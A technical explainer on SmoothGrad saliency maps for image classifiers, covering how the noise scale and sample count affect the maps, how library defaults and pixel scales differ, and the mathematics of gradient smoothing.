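# Choosing the noise scale and sample count for SmoothGrad saliency maps

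## Gradient saliency maps and the two settings SmoothGrad adds

SmoothGrad is a method for explaining an image classifier's output. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues at Google introduced it in *SmoothGrad* (2017). The method produces a saliency map, which scores how much each input pixel influences the classifier's output. Researchers use such maps to check, for instance, whether a classifier that labels a photo "gazelle" responds to the animal or to the grass around it. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the picture, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. The user must choose how strong the noise is and how many copies to average.

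SmoothGrad is still used. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), for example, applies the 2017 formula to maps that show how the pixels of a training image influence a later prediction.

### From a class score to a map

An image classifier computes a number for each class, the class score, and outputs the class with the highest score. A final softmax step can turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), who brought gradient saliency maps to deep image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw scores to isolate the class in question, because the probability of "gazelle" can rise merely when the score for another class falls.

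They start from a simpler case, in which the gazelle score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. The size of each weight would then measure how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one picture a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion). The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. Each derivative measures how fast the score would change if its pixel became very slightly brighter. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass. The resulting map, without noise or averaging, is called the vanilla gradient.

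The gradient measures only how the score responds to small changes in the image, so a feature can matter a great deal to the score and still have a derivative near zero if the score has levelled off around that image.

### Why the maps look speckled

A vanilla gradient map for a gazelle photo tends to look like television static, somewhat denser around the animal. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that this noise arises because the derivative fluctuates sharply with tiny changes in the input. Most image networks use the ReLU activation function, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. This gives the network's output kinks where its slope can jump.

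"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" uses one pixel in one picture to show how much the gradient can change when the picture barely does. The experiment gradually adds a single random noise image with a standard deviation of 0.01, moving in a straight line from the clean picture to the picture plus all of the noise. Along the way, it records the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixel's red, green and blue values. Each is given as a fraction of the largest entry in the whole gradient, to show whether the changes are large enough to matter. A person cannot tell the first image from the last, and the model classifies every image on the path correctly, but the three derivatives change a great deal. The brightness of that pixel in a vanilla gradient map therefore depends on where along the path the picture lies.

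This is one pixel in one picture, and Smilkov and colleagues presented their explanation as a conjecture. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) provide broader evidence in *SAM*, where they added noise with a nominal scale of 0.1 to each of 1,735 ImageNet photos and compared the vanilla gradients before and after. One of their measures was the Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

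The test covered regular models, which are trained in the ordinary way, and robust models, which are trained adversarially. Adversarial training repeatedly finds the small change to a training picture that most increases the model's error, then trains on the altered picture. The robust version of ResNet-50, a widely used network, was less accurate on ImageNet, at 56.25 percent against 75.59 percent for the regular version. But the average rank correlation between the gradients before and after the noise was about 36 times as high for the robust models. Since the coefficient cannot exceed 1, the average for the regular models must have been below 0.03, so the noise left almost nothing of the original ranking. The vanilla gradients of the robust models also showed visible outlines of the object without smoothing.

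Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer a reason why adversarially trained networks have sparse saliency maps. For networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of standard adversarial training, they proved that training favours accurate classifiers whose derivatives have a small average absolute sum. Penalties of this kind push many values to zero, which makes the map sparse. They measured the same trend in ResNet-50, a deep network. However, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training can also make explanations change when the model's scores have barely moved.

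Some of the speckle comes from the network's architecture. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example in which a 2 × 2 filter moves two pixels at a time across a 16 × 16 image of identical pixels. Three of the filter's weights are 1 and the fourth is −1, so one pixel in four gets a derivative of −1, the others get +1, and the map of a blank image shows a regular pattern. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, traced similar patterns in ResNet-50 to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. On the backward pass, the position of that value gets the whole derivative and its neighbours get zero. The pattern also appeared in an untrained network, and it weakened when they substituted average-pooling. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, had earlier proposed another cause, irrelevant features that pass through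 the ReLUs.

These accounts differ on what smoothing removes. Muzellec and colleagues regard the fine detail as mostly artefact. When they filtered it out of the gradient, the gradient predicted the model's response to small input changes almost as well as before. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trace the detail to the function the network has learned. They trained otherwise identical networks with softened versions of ReLU and found that softer versions gave smoother vanilla gradients. On their view, SmoothGrad explains a smoother stand-in for the model, so its map is somewhat less faithful, meaning that it reflects less accurately what the model itself computes. Both effects are probably present in an ordinary network, so a cleaner map is weak evidence of a better explanation.

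### The SmoothGrad procedure

If the derivative at one exact point is erratic, an average over the neighbourhood may be more informative. An exact average over all nearby images is out of reach, since a photo has many thousands of pixel values, so Smilkov and colleagues estimate it by random sampling. Write g(x) for the vanilla gradient of a chosen class at picture x. Then:

**SmoothGrad map at x = (1/n) × [g(x + ε₁) + g(x + ε₂) + … + g(x + εₙ)], with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)**

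The noise added to each pixel is drawn from N(0, σ²), the normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ (sigma). The noise scale is σ, and the sample count n is the number of noisy copies.

1. Fix the picture, the class to explain, σ and n.
2. Draw a noise image, with an independent random number for every colour value of every pixel, and add it to the original picture.
3. Run the network forward on the noisy copy to get the class score, then backward to get the derivative for each pixel.
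4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh noise until there are n gradient maps.
5. Add the maps together pixel by pixel and divide by n.

SmoothGrad uses the same class for every noisy copy, even if the model would label some copies differently. When σ is zero, every copy is identical to the original image, so SmoothGrad returns the vanilla gradient for any n.

SmoothGrad needs n forward and n backward passes, while the vanilla gradient needs one of each, so a map from 50 samples takes about 50 times the computation. The samples are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. The network needs no retraining. The same averaging also works with other gradient-based methods, which is why *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classes SmoothGrad as a denoising step rather than a separate kind of explanation.

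### What sigma and n each control

The noise scale σ and the sample count n both affect how grainy the map looks, but only σ changes the map that SmoothGrad estimates. As n grows, the average converges to this map, called the smoothed gradient. The difference between a map made with finite n and the smoothed gradient is the sampling error, and a larger n makes the estimate more precise.

A network with one input pixel, x, shows how the noise scale σ affects the smoothed gradient. Suppose its score is |x|, which has a kink at zero, and x = 0.1. The vanilla gradient is 1. With σ = 0.01, practically every noisy copy of x is still positive, so the smoothed gradient is also 1. With σ = 0.1, about 16 percent of the copies are negative, where the slope is −1, and the smoothed gradient drops to 0.68. With σ = 1, the copies are split almost equally between positive and negative, and the smoothed gradient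 is only 0.08.

With σ fixed at 0.1, the estimate typically misses 0.68 by about 0.1 with 50 samples and by about 0.01 with 5,000. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, a rate that *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) also cites for SmoothGrad on real networks. More samples make the estimate of 0.68 more precise but won't bring it back to 1 or down to 0.08, so they can't correct for an unsuitable noise scale.

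Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the smoothed gradient is exactly the gradient of another model, whose score for each picture is the original model's average score over noisy versions of that picture. Choosing σ therefore means choosing which blurred version of the classifier to explain.

The noise level is σ divided by the range of pixel values, expressed as a percentage. The range matters because a σ of 0.15 is substantial on a scale from 0 to 1 but invisible on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual advice of 10 to 20 percent noise refers to this ratio.

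### Squares and variances

Two common variants draw the same noisy gradients but combine them differently. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) describe it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* as an unpublished variant that was the default in the open-source SmoothGrad code. That code and the formula in the 2017 paper can therefore produce different maps from the same σ and n. VarGrad, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, takes the variance of the noisy gradients.

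If four noisy copies give one pixel the derivatives 3, −3, 2 and −1, SmoothGrad returns their mean, 0.25, because the positive and negative values nearly cancel. SmoothGrad-Squared returns the mean of their squares, 5.75. VarGrad subtracts the square of the mean from that and returns 5.69. SmoothGrad therefore scores the pixel as nearly irrelevant, while the other two methods score it as important. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give almost the same result whenever the mean is small, and Hooker and colleagues report that it is small for many images.

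Some descriptions of SmoothGrad, including the main formula in Sarpong and Commey's survey, take the absolute value of each gradient before averaging. In the example, this gives 2.25. Sarpong and Commey point out that the resulting average is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model.

### From numbers to a picture

A colour photo has three derivatives per pixel, which can be positive or negative, so a saliency map needs a rule for displaying them. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest magnitude of the three. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps for ImageNet photos. They suggested that this is because a dark ball on a bright background produces negative derivatives and a bright ball on a dark background produces positive ones, though both are evidence for "ball". In MNIST, the handwritten digits are always white, so the sign is informative and worth keeping.

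The SmoothGrad paper also caps the values at the 99th percentile. A few pixels usually have derivatives far above the rest, and if the colour scale extends to include them, the map can look almost entirely black. Capping doesn't change the order of the other 99 percent of pixels, whereas taking absolute values does reorder pixels and so can change numerical comparisons as well as the map's appearance.

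Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. For two methods that multiply gradients by the input image, the rank correlation between the two sets of maps stayed high when they used absolute values, but when they kept the signs, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

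### Measures for comparing and scoring maps

Besides the Spearman coefficient, studies of SmoothGrad often report the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of two images within a small sliding window. A value of 1 means the images are identical, and values near 0 mean they have little in common. Two maps can highlight the same shape but rank their pixels quite differently, so SSIM and the Spearman coefficient can differ.

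The similarity between two maps doesn't show whether either is right. Many studies test this with insertion and deletion scores, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed in *RISE*. To compute the deletion score, they remove pixels in order of saliency, highest first, and measure the area under the curve of class probability. Lower is better, because the probability drops early if the pixels that matter are removed first. For the insertion score, they add pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred image, and a larger area is better. Muzellec and colleagues subtract deletion from insertion and use the difference as their measure of faithfulness.

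The insertion and deletion scores both depend on what replaces a missing pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues delete pixels by setting them to a constant value, but they insert pixels into a blurred copy of the photo, because sharp-edged patches on a plain canvas can look like objects (an oval patch may be mistaken for a balloon). Bansal and colleagues start insertion from an image of zeros. Petsiuk and colleagues observed that the blurred canvas raises the insertion scores of every method they tested, so scores from papers with different canvases are not directly comparable.

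## Where the 10 to 20 percent rule comes from and what the percentage measures

The advice to use 10 to 20 percent noise is older than the insertion and deletion scores. Smilkov and colleagues chose that range in 2017 by comparing maps by eye, because they considered the numerical evaluation of saliency maps an unsolved problem.

### The original experiment

The main test in the SmoothGrad paper used Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, and five photos from ImageNet's gazelle class. The maps appear in a grid, with a row for each photo and a column for each noise level. The first column shows the vanilla gradient, at 0 percent noise, and the noise increases with each column after it. Each map in the later columns averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the photo.

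Smilkov and colleagues judged that the middle columns, at 10 to 20 percent noise, seemed to balance the sharpness of the map against the structure of the original photo. They added that this range gave generally good results for Inception, the only ImageNet network in the paper, and that the ideal level "depends on the input". Later recommendations often omit both qualifications. For example, the manual of Xplique, a library of explanation methods, recommends a noise level of about 20 percent of the input range.

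A companion figure repeats the test on five handwritten digits from MNIST, with a small convolutional network and 100 samples per map. Smilkov and colleagues named no best level for the digits, but Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, took the figure to show that about 70 percent works best. If they are right, the best level for digits is at least three times the best level for photos. Contrast may be part of the reason, though nobody has tested that explanation on these figures. A white stroke on a black background differs from its surroundings by nearly the whole pixel range, while a gazelle may differ from dry grass by only a fifth of it, so noise of 10 percent would be half as large as the difference between the animal and the grass.

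Five photos of one kind of animal can show that moderate noise makes Inception's maps look cleaner than no noise, but not whether 10 percent is better than 20 or whether either level suits other subjects. In a separate comparison of SmoothGrad with other methods, Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and found that smoothing helped most when the object stood against a uniform background. They suggested that noise might affect different textures differently. Because they were comparing methods, their finding doesn't show how the best noise level changes with the background.

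All the noisy gazelle maps use 50 samples, but gradients usually vary more among noisy copies of the image that lie further apart, so the sampling error probably grows with the noise level. A grainy map at a high noise level could therefore be a poor estimate of a good smoothed gradient. More samples at the higher noise levels would have been needed to tell whether the grain comes from sampling error or from the smoothed gradient itself.

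The rule's largest limitation is that it relies on judging maps by eye. For a photo of a gazelle, a viewer tends to prefer the map that outlines the animal. If the network recognised gazelles by the grass, the faithful map would highlight the grass, and the viewer would reject it. Smilkov and colleagues named better metrics as future work and proposed checking maps against databases of hand-drawn object outlines. That would make the judgement less subjective, but it would still favour maps that highlight the object, whether or not the network uses it.

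### Converting the percentage into sigma

The noise level is σ/(x_max − x_min), so σ is the noise level times the range of pixel values. For pixels from 0 to 255, a noise level of 10 percent gives a σ of 25.5. The noise then changes about two thirds of the colour values by less than 25.5, and about one in twenty by more than 51.

The 2017 paper is itself a source of confusion here. Its main text uses "noise level" as another name for σ, while the caption of the gazelle figure uses the same words for the ratio. The two agree only when the pixel range is exactly 1. On other scales they can be far apart:

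| Pixel values run from | Range | σ at 10 percent | σ at 20 percent | Noise level if σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 255 | 25.5 | 51 | 0.4 percent |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 100 percent |
| −1 to 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50 percent |
| −2.12 to 2.64 (normalised ImageNet) | 4.76 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 21 percent |

The last row follows from how PyTorch prepares photos for its pretrained ImageNet models. It scales the pixels to run from 0 to 1, subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. For red, the mean is 0.485 and the standard deviation is 0.229, so a red value of 0 becomes −0.485/0.229, or −2.12. For blue, the mean is 0.406 and the standard deviation is 0.225, so a blue value of 1 becomes 0.594/0.225, or 2.64. These are the lowest and highest values that any channel can reach.

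No single channel spans the full range of 4.76. Red spans 4.37, green 4.46 and blue 4.44, so a σ of 0.48, which is 10 percent of the full range, is nearly 11 percent of each channel's own range. This difference is too small to matter when the recommended band runs from 10 to 20 percent.

Confusing the scales can change the noise level without causing an error. A σ of 1.0 on normalised photos is just above the recommended band. If a user moves the normalisation inside the model, so that SmoothGrad receives pixels from 0 to 1, the same σ amounts to 100 percent noise and pushes most pixel values outside the valid range. On pixels from 0 to 255, the same σ would produce samples that barely differ from the image used for the vanilla gradient.

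When pixel values are divided by the dataset's standard deviation, a σ of 1.0 also equals roughly one standard deviation of the original pixel values, which for ImageNet photos is 22 or 23 percent of a channel's range. This helps in reading papers that give σ as a multiple of that standard deviation.

### The range of the image or the range of the dataset

The formula does not specify which maximum and minimum to use. The table above uses the full range that the input format allows, but some software uses the lowest and highest values in the input image. InterpretDL, a library for the PaddlePaddle framework, computes the range separately for each image after preprocessing. MONAI, a toolkit for medical imaging, also takes the range from the input.

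For a photo that contains both deep black and bright white, it makes little difference whether the percentage refers to the full range of pixel values or the photo's own range. But a photo taken in fog might have pixel values only between 0.4 and 0.6. Noise of 10 percent then means a σ of 0.1 under the full range from 0 to 1, and 0.02 under the photo's own range of 0.2. A user who sets 10 percent by the photo's own range is therefore applying 2 percent by the full range.

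Normalising first changes the result again, because it shifts the three colour channels by different amounts. After PyTorch's normalisation, the foggy photo's values run from −0.37 (the darkest red) to 0.86 (the brightest blue). Ten percent of that 1.23 range gives a σ of about 0.12. The dataset convention uses the full range and would give 0.48, so the noise is about a quarter of that level, compared with a fifth before normalisation.

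An image's range depends only on its darkest and brightest pixels. Adding one black speck and one white highlight to a foggy photo would raise σ to its full value, even if nothing else changed. In a CT scan, a few very bright pixels from a metal implant could increase the noise on all the surrounding soft tissue, unless an earlier step had clipped the intensities. A completely uniform greyscale image has a range of zero, so it would get no noise.

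Scaling the noise to each image's pixel range keeps it from overwhelming a low-contrast image. But it also means that the maps for low-contrast and high-contrast images describe classifiers smoothed by different amounts, so a fixed σ is easier to interpret when comparing maps across a dataset. A paper that reports only "10 percent noise" doesn't give readers enough to reproduce its maps, because they also need to know the pixel scale and where the range comes from.

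### Defaults in current software

Many users never choose σ or n and use their library's defaults. Most of the libraries compared here take the noise scale as a fraction of the input's range: InterpretDL, MONAI, Zennit (built on PyTorch), innsight (an R package), and the *Saliency Library* from PAIR, the Google research group behind SmoothGrad. Xplique, Captum (an explanation library for PyTorch), and SignXAI take σ itself, in the input's units.

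The percentages below convert each default into a noise level. They assume an image that fills the whole pixel range.

| Library | Default noise setting | Unit | Noise level, pixels 0 to 1 | Noise level, normalised ImageNet | Default n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterpretDL | 0.1 | fraction of the image's range | 10 percent | 10 percent | 50 |
| Xplique | 0.2 | σ in input units | 20 percent | 4 percent | 50 |
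| PAIR | 0.15 | fraction of the range | 15 percent | 15 percent | 25 |
| Captum | 1.0 | σ in input units | 100 percent | 21 percent | 5 |
| Zennit | 0.1 | fraction of the range | 10 percent | 10 percent | 20 |
| MONAI | 0.15 | fraction of the image's range | 15 percent | 15 percent | 25 |
| innsight | 0.1 | fraction of the range | 10 percent | 10 percent | 50 |
| SignXAI | 1.0 | σ in input units | 100 percent | 21 percent | 16 |

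The libraries that set the noise as a fraction of the input range all have defaults within the 10 to 20 percent band. For the other three, the percentage depends on the user's preprocessing. Xplique's default of 0.2 matches its manual's advice only for pixels from 0 to 1. The manual gives 0.4 for inputs from −1 to 1, but the software doesn't adjust the default. Captum's default of 1.0 is reasonable for normalised photos but far too strong for pixels from 0 to 1. Captum may not assume a particular range because it also accepts inputs other than images.

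The default sample counts differ by a factor of ten. Smilkov and colleagues saw little visible change above 50 samples, but only three of the eight libraries use 50 by default. At the same σ, a Captum map made with the default 5 samples has about three times the sampling error of a 50-sample map. The example in Captum's tutorial on image models, *TorchVision Interpret*, uses a σ of one and 10 samples. It also differs considerably from the 2017 formula because it averages squared values and smooths integrated gradients, a method that accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline image to the input.

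Two libraries can produce different maps from the same σ and n. MONAI and PAIR's function both square each gradient by default, which fits Hooker and colleagues' observation that the open-source code defaulted to SmoothGrad-Squared. InterpretDL averages the gradients without squaring them, but it differentiates the class probability, whereas Smilkov and colleagues differentiated the class score.

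The effect of noise depends on whether the gradient is taken of the class probability or the class score. In a classifier with two classes, the gradient of the probability p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the two scores. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If noise moves p to 0.5 on some copies and leaves it at 0.99 on others, the copies at 0.5 count about 25 times as much in the average, other things being equal. The gradient of the class score has no such factor. A noise level that Smilkov and colleagues found suitable for scores may therefore suit probabilities less well, but no one appears to have tested this by repeating their gazelle grid with probabilities.

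### Settings in published work

Noise scales vary much more in research papers than in the software. To test whether a company reveals its model by publishing saliency maps, Milli and colleagues trained copies of a classifier to match its gradients. They repeated the test with SmoothGrad maps, since a company might publish those instead, and chose σ by looking for the best maps.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photos, they tried two networks and found no σ that gave a sharp map. They settled on the dataset's standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for pixels from 0 to 1. That is a noise level of 25 percent, close to the usual 10 to 20 percent. On MNIST they preferred a σ of 1,000 times the dataset's standard deviation. That standard deviation is about 0.31 on the same scale, so this σ is about 300 times the pixel range.

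Milli and colleagues considered the gap between their two settings qualitatively similar to the gap between 70 percent on MNIST and 10 to 20 percent on ImageNet. The direction is the same, but their MNIST value is more than 400 times 70 percent. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because the main text uses σ for the variance of the noise and the appendix uses it for the standard deviation. Even if 1,000 times the dataset's value was the variance, the noise's standard deviation would still have been about 17 times the pixel range.

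At either strength, the digit is negligible beside the noise. Noisy copies of a 3 and a 7 are practically indistinguishable, so the smoothed gradient for a given class should be almost the same for both. The resulting map may look like a clear digit yet contain almost no information about the particular input. Someone choosing the noise level by eye could miss this problem, which is more extreme here than the gazelle photos could show.

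Milli and colleagues set out to show that saliency maps can leak a model, and the odd settings matter little for that purpose. They used only 10 samples to save computation, and noted that the noisier maps should make copying a model harder. Copies trained on SmoothGrad maps still learned about as fast as copies trained on vanilla gradients. However, this result gives no reason to use such a σ for explaining a decision.

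*Smooth Grad-CAM++* (Omeiza, Speakman and colleagues, 2019) applies SmoothGrad's noise to Grad-CAM++, which builds a coarse heat map from the feature maps of a late network layer, weighted by derivatives of the class score. The smoothed version averages those derivatives over noisy copies of the input. The published examples use a σ of 0.3 and 5 samples on VGG-16, an older image network.

Omeiza and colleagues didn't state the pixel range. On pixels from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.3 would be 30 percent noise, but on pixels from 0 to 255 it would be about 0.1 percent, too little to see. Their code defaults to a σ of 0.15 and zero noisy samples, so it does no smoothing unless the user changes the sample count. They advised users to vary both values until the map looks satisfactory. They based their comparison on a few images, so the good localisation they reported can't be credited to the noise setting.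 A coarse heat map also has much less fine speckle to remove than a pixel-level gradient, so a setting that works for one is weak guidance for the other.

More recent work can stay close to the 2017 advice without always following it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a noise level of 10 percent of the normalised pixel range and 50 samples for maps of photos from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday scenes, but 5 percent and 30 samples for a numerical test on CIFAR-10. In both cases the maps explain how similar a training image and a test image are in their effect on the network's parameters, whereas the 2017 advice was for maps that explain class scores.

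The CIFAR-10 test checked whether the highlighted pixels of a training image influence the network. The experimenters kept only the most salient pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset mean, trained the network for one more step on the altered image and measured the change in its loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.078 on average with the top 20 percent of pixels and rose by 0.083 with a random 20 percent. The salient pixels had a statistically clear advantage at every share from 10 to 60 percent. So maps made with half the lowest recommended noise level can carry information about a network. The test used only that noise level, so it is unknown whether 10 or 20 percent would have done better.

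## Why the noise scale changes the map: the mathematics of smoothing

Published noise scales run from a few percent of the pixel range to many times that range, and SmoothGrad estimates a different smoothed gradient at each one. For a given noise scale σ, the smoothed gradient is a blurred version of the vanilla gradient and, equivalently, the slope of a straight line fitted to the model's scores. A model with a single input, x, is enough to derive both descriptions.

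### The gradient convolved with a Gaussian

Let f be the class score and g its derivative, the vanilla gradient. The noise t follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Call its bell-shaped density φ(t). With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad computes:

**smoothed gradient at x = ∫ g(x + t) φ(t) dt**

This operation convolves g with a Gaussian. It replaces the value of g at x with a weighted average of the values around it. About 68 percent of the weight lies within one σ of x and about 95 percent within two, so σ sets the width of the average.

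Averaging the score's gradient over the noise gives the same result as blurring the score with that noise and then differentiating it, so the smoothed gradient is the exact gradient of a blurred classifier. This holds only if the score has no jumps. ReLU networks meet this condition because their scores have kinks but no jumps. With a hard threshold, where the score jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, the derivative is zero everywhere else, so SmoothGrad returns zero at any noise scale even though the blurred score rises near the threshold.

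In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) place SmoothGrad in a general theory of gradient smoothing based on mollifiers, which are weighting functions used to smooth another function. SmoothGrad estimates the smoothed gradient by random sampling (a Monte Carlo estimate). A wider mollifier gives a smoother function, and as the width shrinks to zero, the original gradient returns. Their definition requires a mollifier to be exactly zero beyond some distance, which a Gaussian never is, but its tails are thin enough that this makes no practical difference. Zhou and colleagues also built four alternatives to the Gaussian. With those, the map that the average approaches depends on the weighting function's shape as well as its width.

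SmoothGrad's blur averages the derivative for one pixel over slightly different versions of the picture, whereas the blur in photo-editing software averages each pixel with its neighbours in the same picture. SmoothGrad's formula therefore doesn't force neighbouring pixels in the map to have similar values. For example, a linear classifier with random weights has the same gradient at every picture, so its map stays speckled however much noise the user adds.

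### The slope of the best linear fit

The other description comes from Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. Suppose someone draws many noisy copies a of the input x, records the score f(a) for each, plots the scores against the copies and fits a straight line by least squares. The slope of that line is the smoothed gradient:

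**smoothed gradient at x = cov(a, f(a)) / σ²**

The covariance cov(a, f(a)) measures how strongly the score rises and falls with the input. Dividing it by σ², the variance of the noisy copies, gives the ordinary formula for a regression slope.

The proof uses the fact that the slope of the bell curve φ at t is −t/σ² times its height. Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to φ, turning ∫ f′(x + t) φ(t) dt into ∫ f(x + t) (t/σ²) φ(t) dt. Because the noise averages to zero, the new integral is the covariance of the noise and the score, divided by σ². This result is Stein's lemma. In an image, each pixel has its own coefficient, which depends only on how the score varies with that pixel, because the noise on different pixels is independent.

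Agarwal and colleagues used the result to connect SmoothGrad with LIME, a method that explains a model by perturbing its input and fitting a simple model to the outputs. They defined a variant for continuous inputs, C-LIME, which fits an unweighted linear model to Gaussian samples. They proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same explanation. In tests on one simulated and two real tabular datasets, the average distance between the two explanations shrank as the number of samples grew. The proof doesn't cover LIME's default version, which first sorts each feature's values into bins.

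In the regression view, σ sets the size of the region that the line has to fit. When σ is very small, the line follows the tangent at x, but when σ is large, the same line has to fit parts of the function that may behave quite differently.

A straight line can also summarize a function poorly. For f(x) = |x| at x = 0, the score rises equally on both sides, so the best line is flat for every σ. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain the general cause. When the noise is symmetric around x, SmoothGrad captures only the odd part of the function, which changes by opposite amounts when x moves up and down. Any response that is the same for brightening and darkening a pixel cancels out, whatever the choice of σ. They consider this a defect, since an explanation should reflect a pixel's total contribution.

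### A worked example with a fast and a slow ripple

The following function has structure at two scales:

**f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100πx) + 0.1 sin(4πx)**

Let x run from 0 to 1, like the brightness of a pixel, so that a σ of 0.1 is a noise level of 10 percent. The score rises steadily with x, and two ripples sit on top of the rise. The fast ripple completes 50 cycles between 0 and 1 and has a height of only 0.01, so it would hardly show on a plot. The slow one completes 2 cycles and is ten times as high. The derivative looks very different:

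**f′(x) = 1 + 3.14 cos(100πx) + 1.26 cos(4πx)**

Differentiation multiplies each ripple by its frequency, so the fast ripple is 2.5 times as large as the slow one in the gradient. The vanilla gradient is 5.40 at x = 0 but −0.89 at x = 0.01, so a one percent change in brightness reverses the pixel's apparent effect.

Averaging over noise shrinks each ripple by a factor that depends on its frequency k, the number of cycles per unit of x. For a noisy copy x + t, the ripple cos(2πk(x + t)) splits into cos(2πkx) cos(2πkt) − sin(2πkx) sin(2πkt). The sine of the noise averages to zero by symmetry. The cosine of the noise averages to exp(−2π²k²σ²), a standard property of the normal distribution. The ripple therefore keeps its frequency and position, and only its height changes:

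**height after smoothing = height before smoothing × exp(−2π²k²σ²)**

The table applies this factor to both ripples and then adds up the smoothed gradient at three values of x.

| σ | Fast ripple in the gradient | Slow ripple in the gradient | Smoothed gradient at x = 0 | At x = 0.01 | At x = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.14 | 1.26 | 5.40 | −0.89 | −3.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.25 | 2.27 | 2.21 | −0.27 |
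| 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.03 | 2.03 | 2.02 | −0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

A σ of 0.01 removes nearly all of the fast ripple and barely changes the slow one, so the values at 0 and 0.01 now agree. A σ of 0.2 reduces the slow ripple to about 4 percent of its original height, leaving a value close to the steady rise of 1.

At x = 0.25, the smoothed gradient is −0.27 for σ = 0.01 and 0.95 for σ = 0.2, so its sign depends on σ. Both values are correct, because the score falls close to 0.25 but rises over a wider range. A user asking whether brightening this pixel raises the score has to specify how much to brighten it.

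As a rule of thumb, this factor means that a ripple loses half its height when σ is about a fifth of its wavelength (the length of one cycle) and 99 percent when σ is about half the wavelength. For this function, the usually recommended 10 to 20 percent noise is far more than is needed to remove the fast ripple, and it removes between 55 and 96 percent of the slow one. We can't yet draw conclusions about real classifiers from this, because nobody knows their ripples in advance.

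### From one input to a whole image

A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values, and SmoothGrad adds independent noise to each. The ripple formula still holds if k counts the cycles along the direction in which the score ripples, because Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of σ in every direction. But the noise has much less effect on a pattern that involves many pixels.

Suppose a score depends on the average brightness of a 100 by 100 pixel greyscale patch. Noise with a σ of 0.1 changes each pixel considerably, but the changes mostly cancel in the average of 10,000 pixels, which moves by only about 0.001. In general, the average of m pixels has noise of σ/√m. If the function in the earlier example took the patch average as its input instead of a single pixel, noise of 10 percent would leave even the fast ripple at 95 percent of its height.

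The same σ can therefore erase a model's response to one pixel and preserve an equally fast response to a broad area. This may partly explain why noise can remove speckle from a map without removing the object. It also fits Mehrpanah and colleagues' observation that fine spatial detail in an image tends to be high-frequency for the model too, although the two kinds of frequency differ in principle.

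The word "neighbourhood" is also slightly misleading, because an image has so many values. Across all 150,528 of them, the distance between the original and a noisy copy is close to σ√150,528, or about 38.8 when σ is 0.1. This distance varies very little from copy to copy, so almost no copies lie close to the original. SmoothGrad therefore averages gradients over a thin shell around the image, and a larger σ moves the shell outwards.

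### The gradient and the noise as a band-pass filter

A high-pass filter favours fast ripples, and a low-pass filter favours slow ones. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah and colleagues describe the gradient as a high-pass filter and the noise as a low-pass filter. SmoothGrad combines the two into a band-pass filter, which favours a band of frequencies in between.

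Taking the gradient multiplies the amplitude of a ripple of frequency k in the score by 2πk, and averaging over the noise multiplies it by exp(−2π²k²σ²). The product of these factors is small for very slow ripples, peaks at k = 1/(2πσ) and then drops quickly. The peak is at about 16 cycles per unit for σ = 0.01 and 0.8 for σ = 0.2. On this account, σ sets the band of frequencies to which the map is most sensitive.

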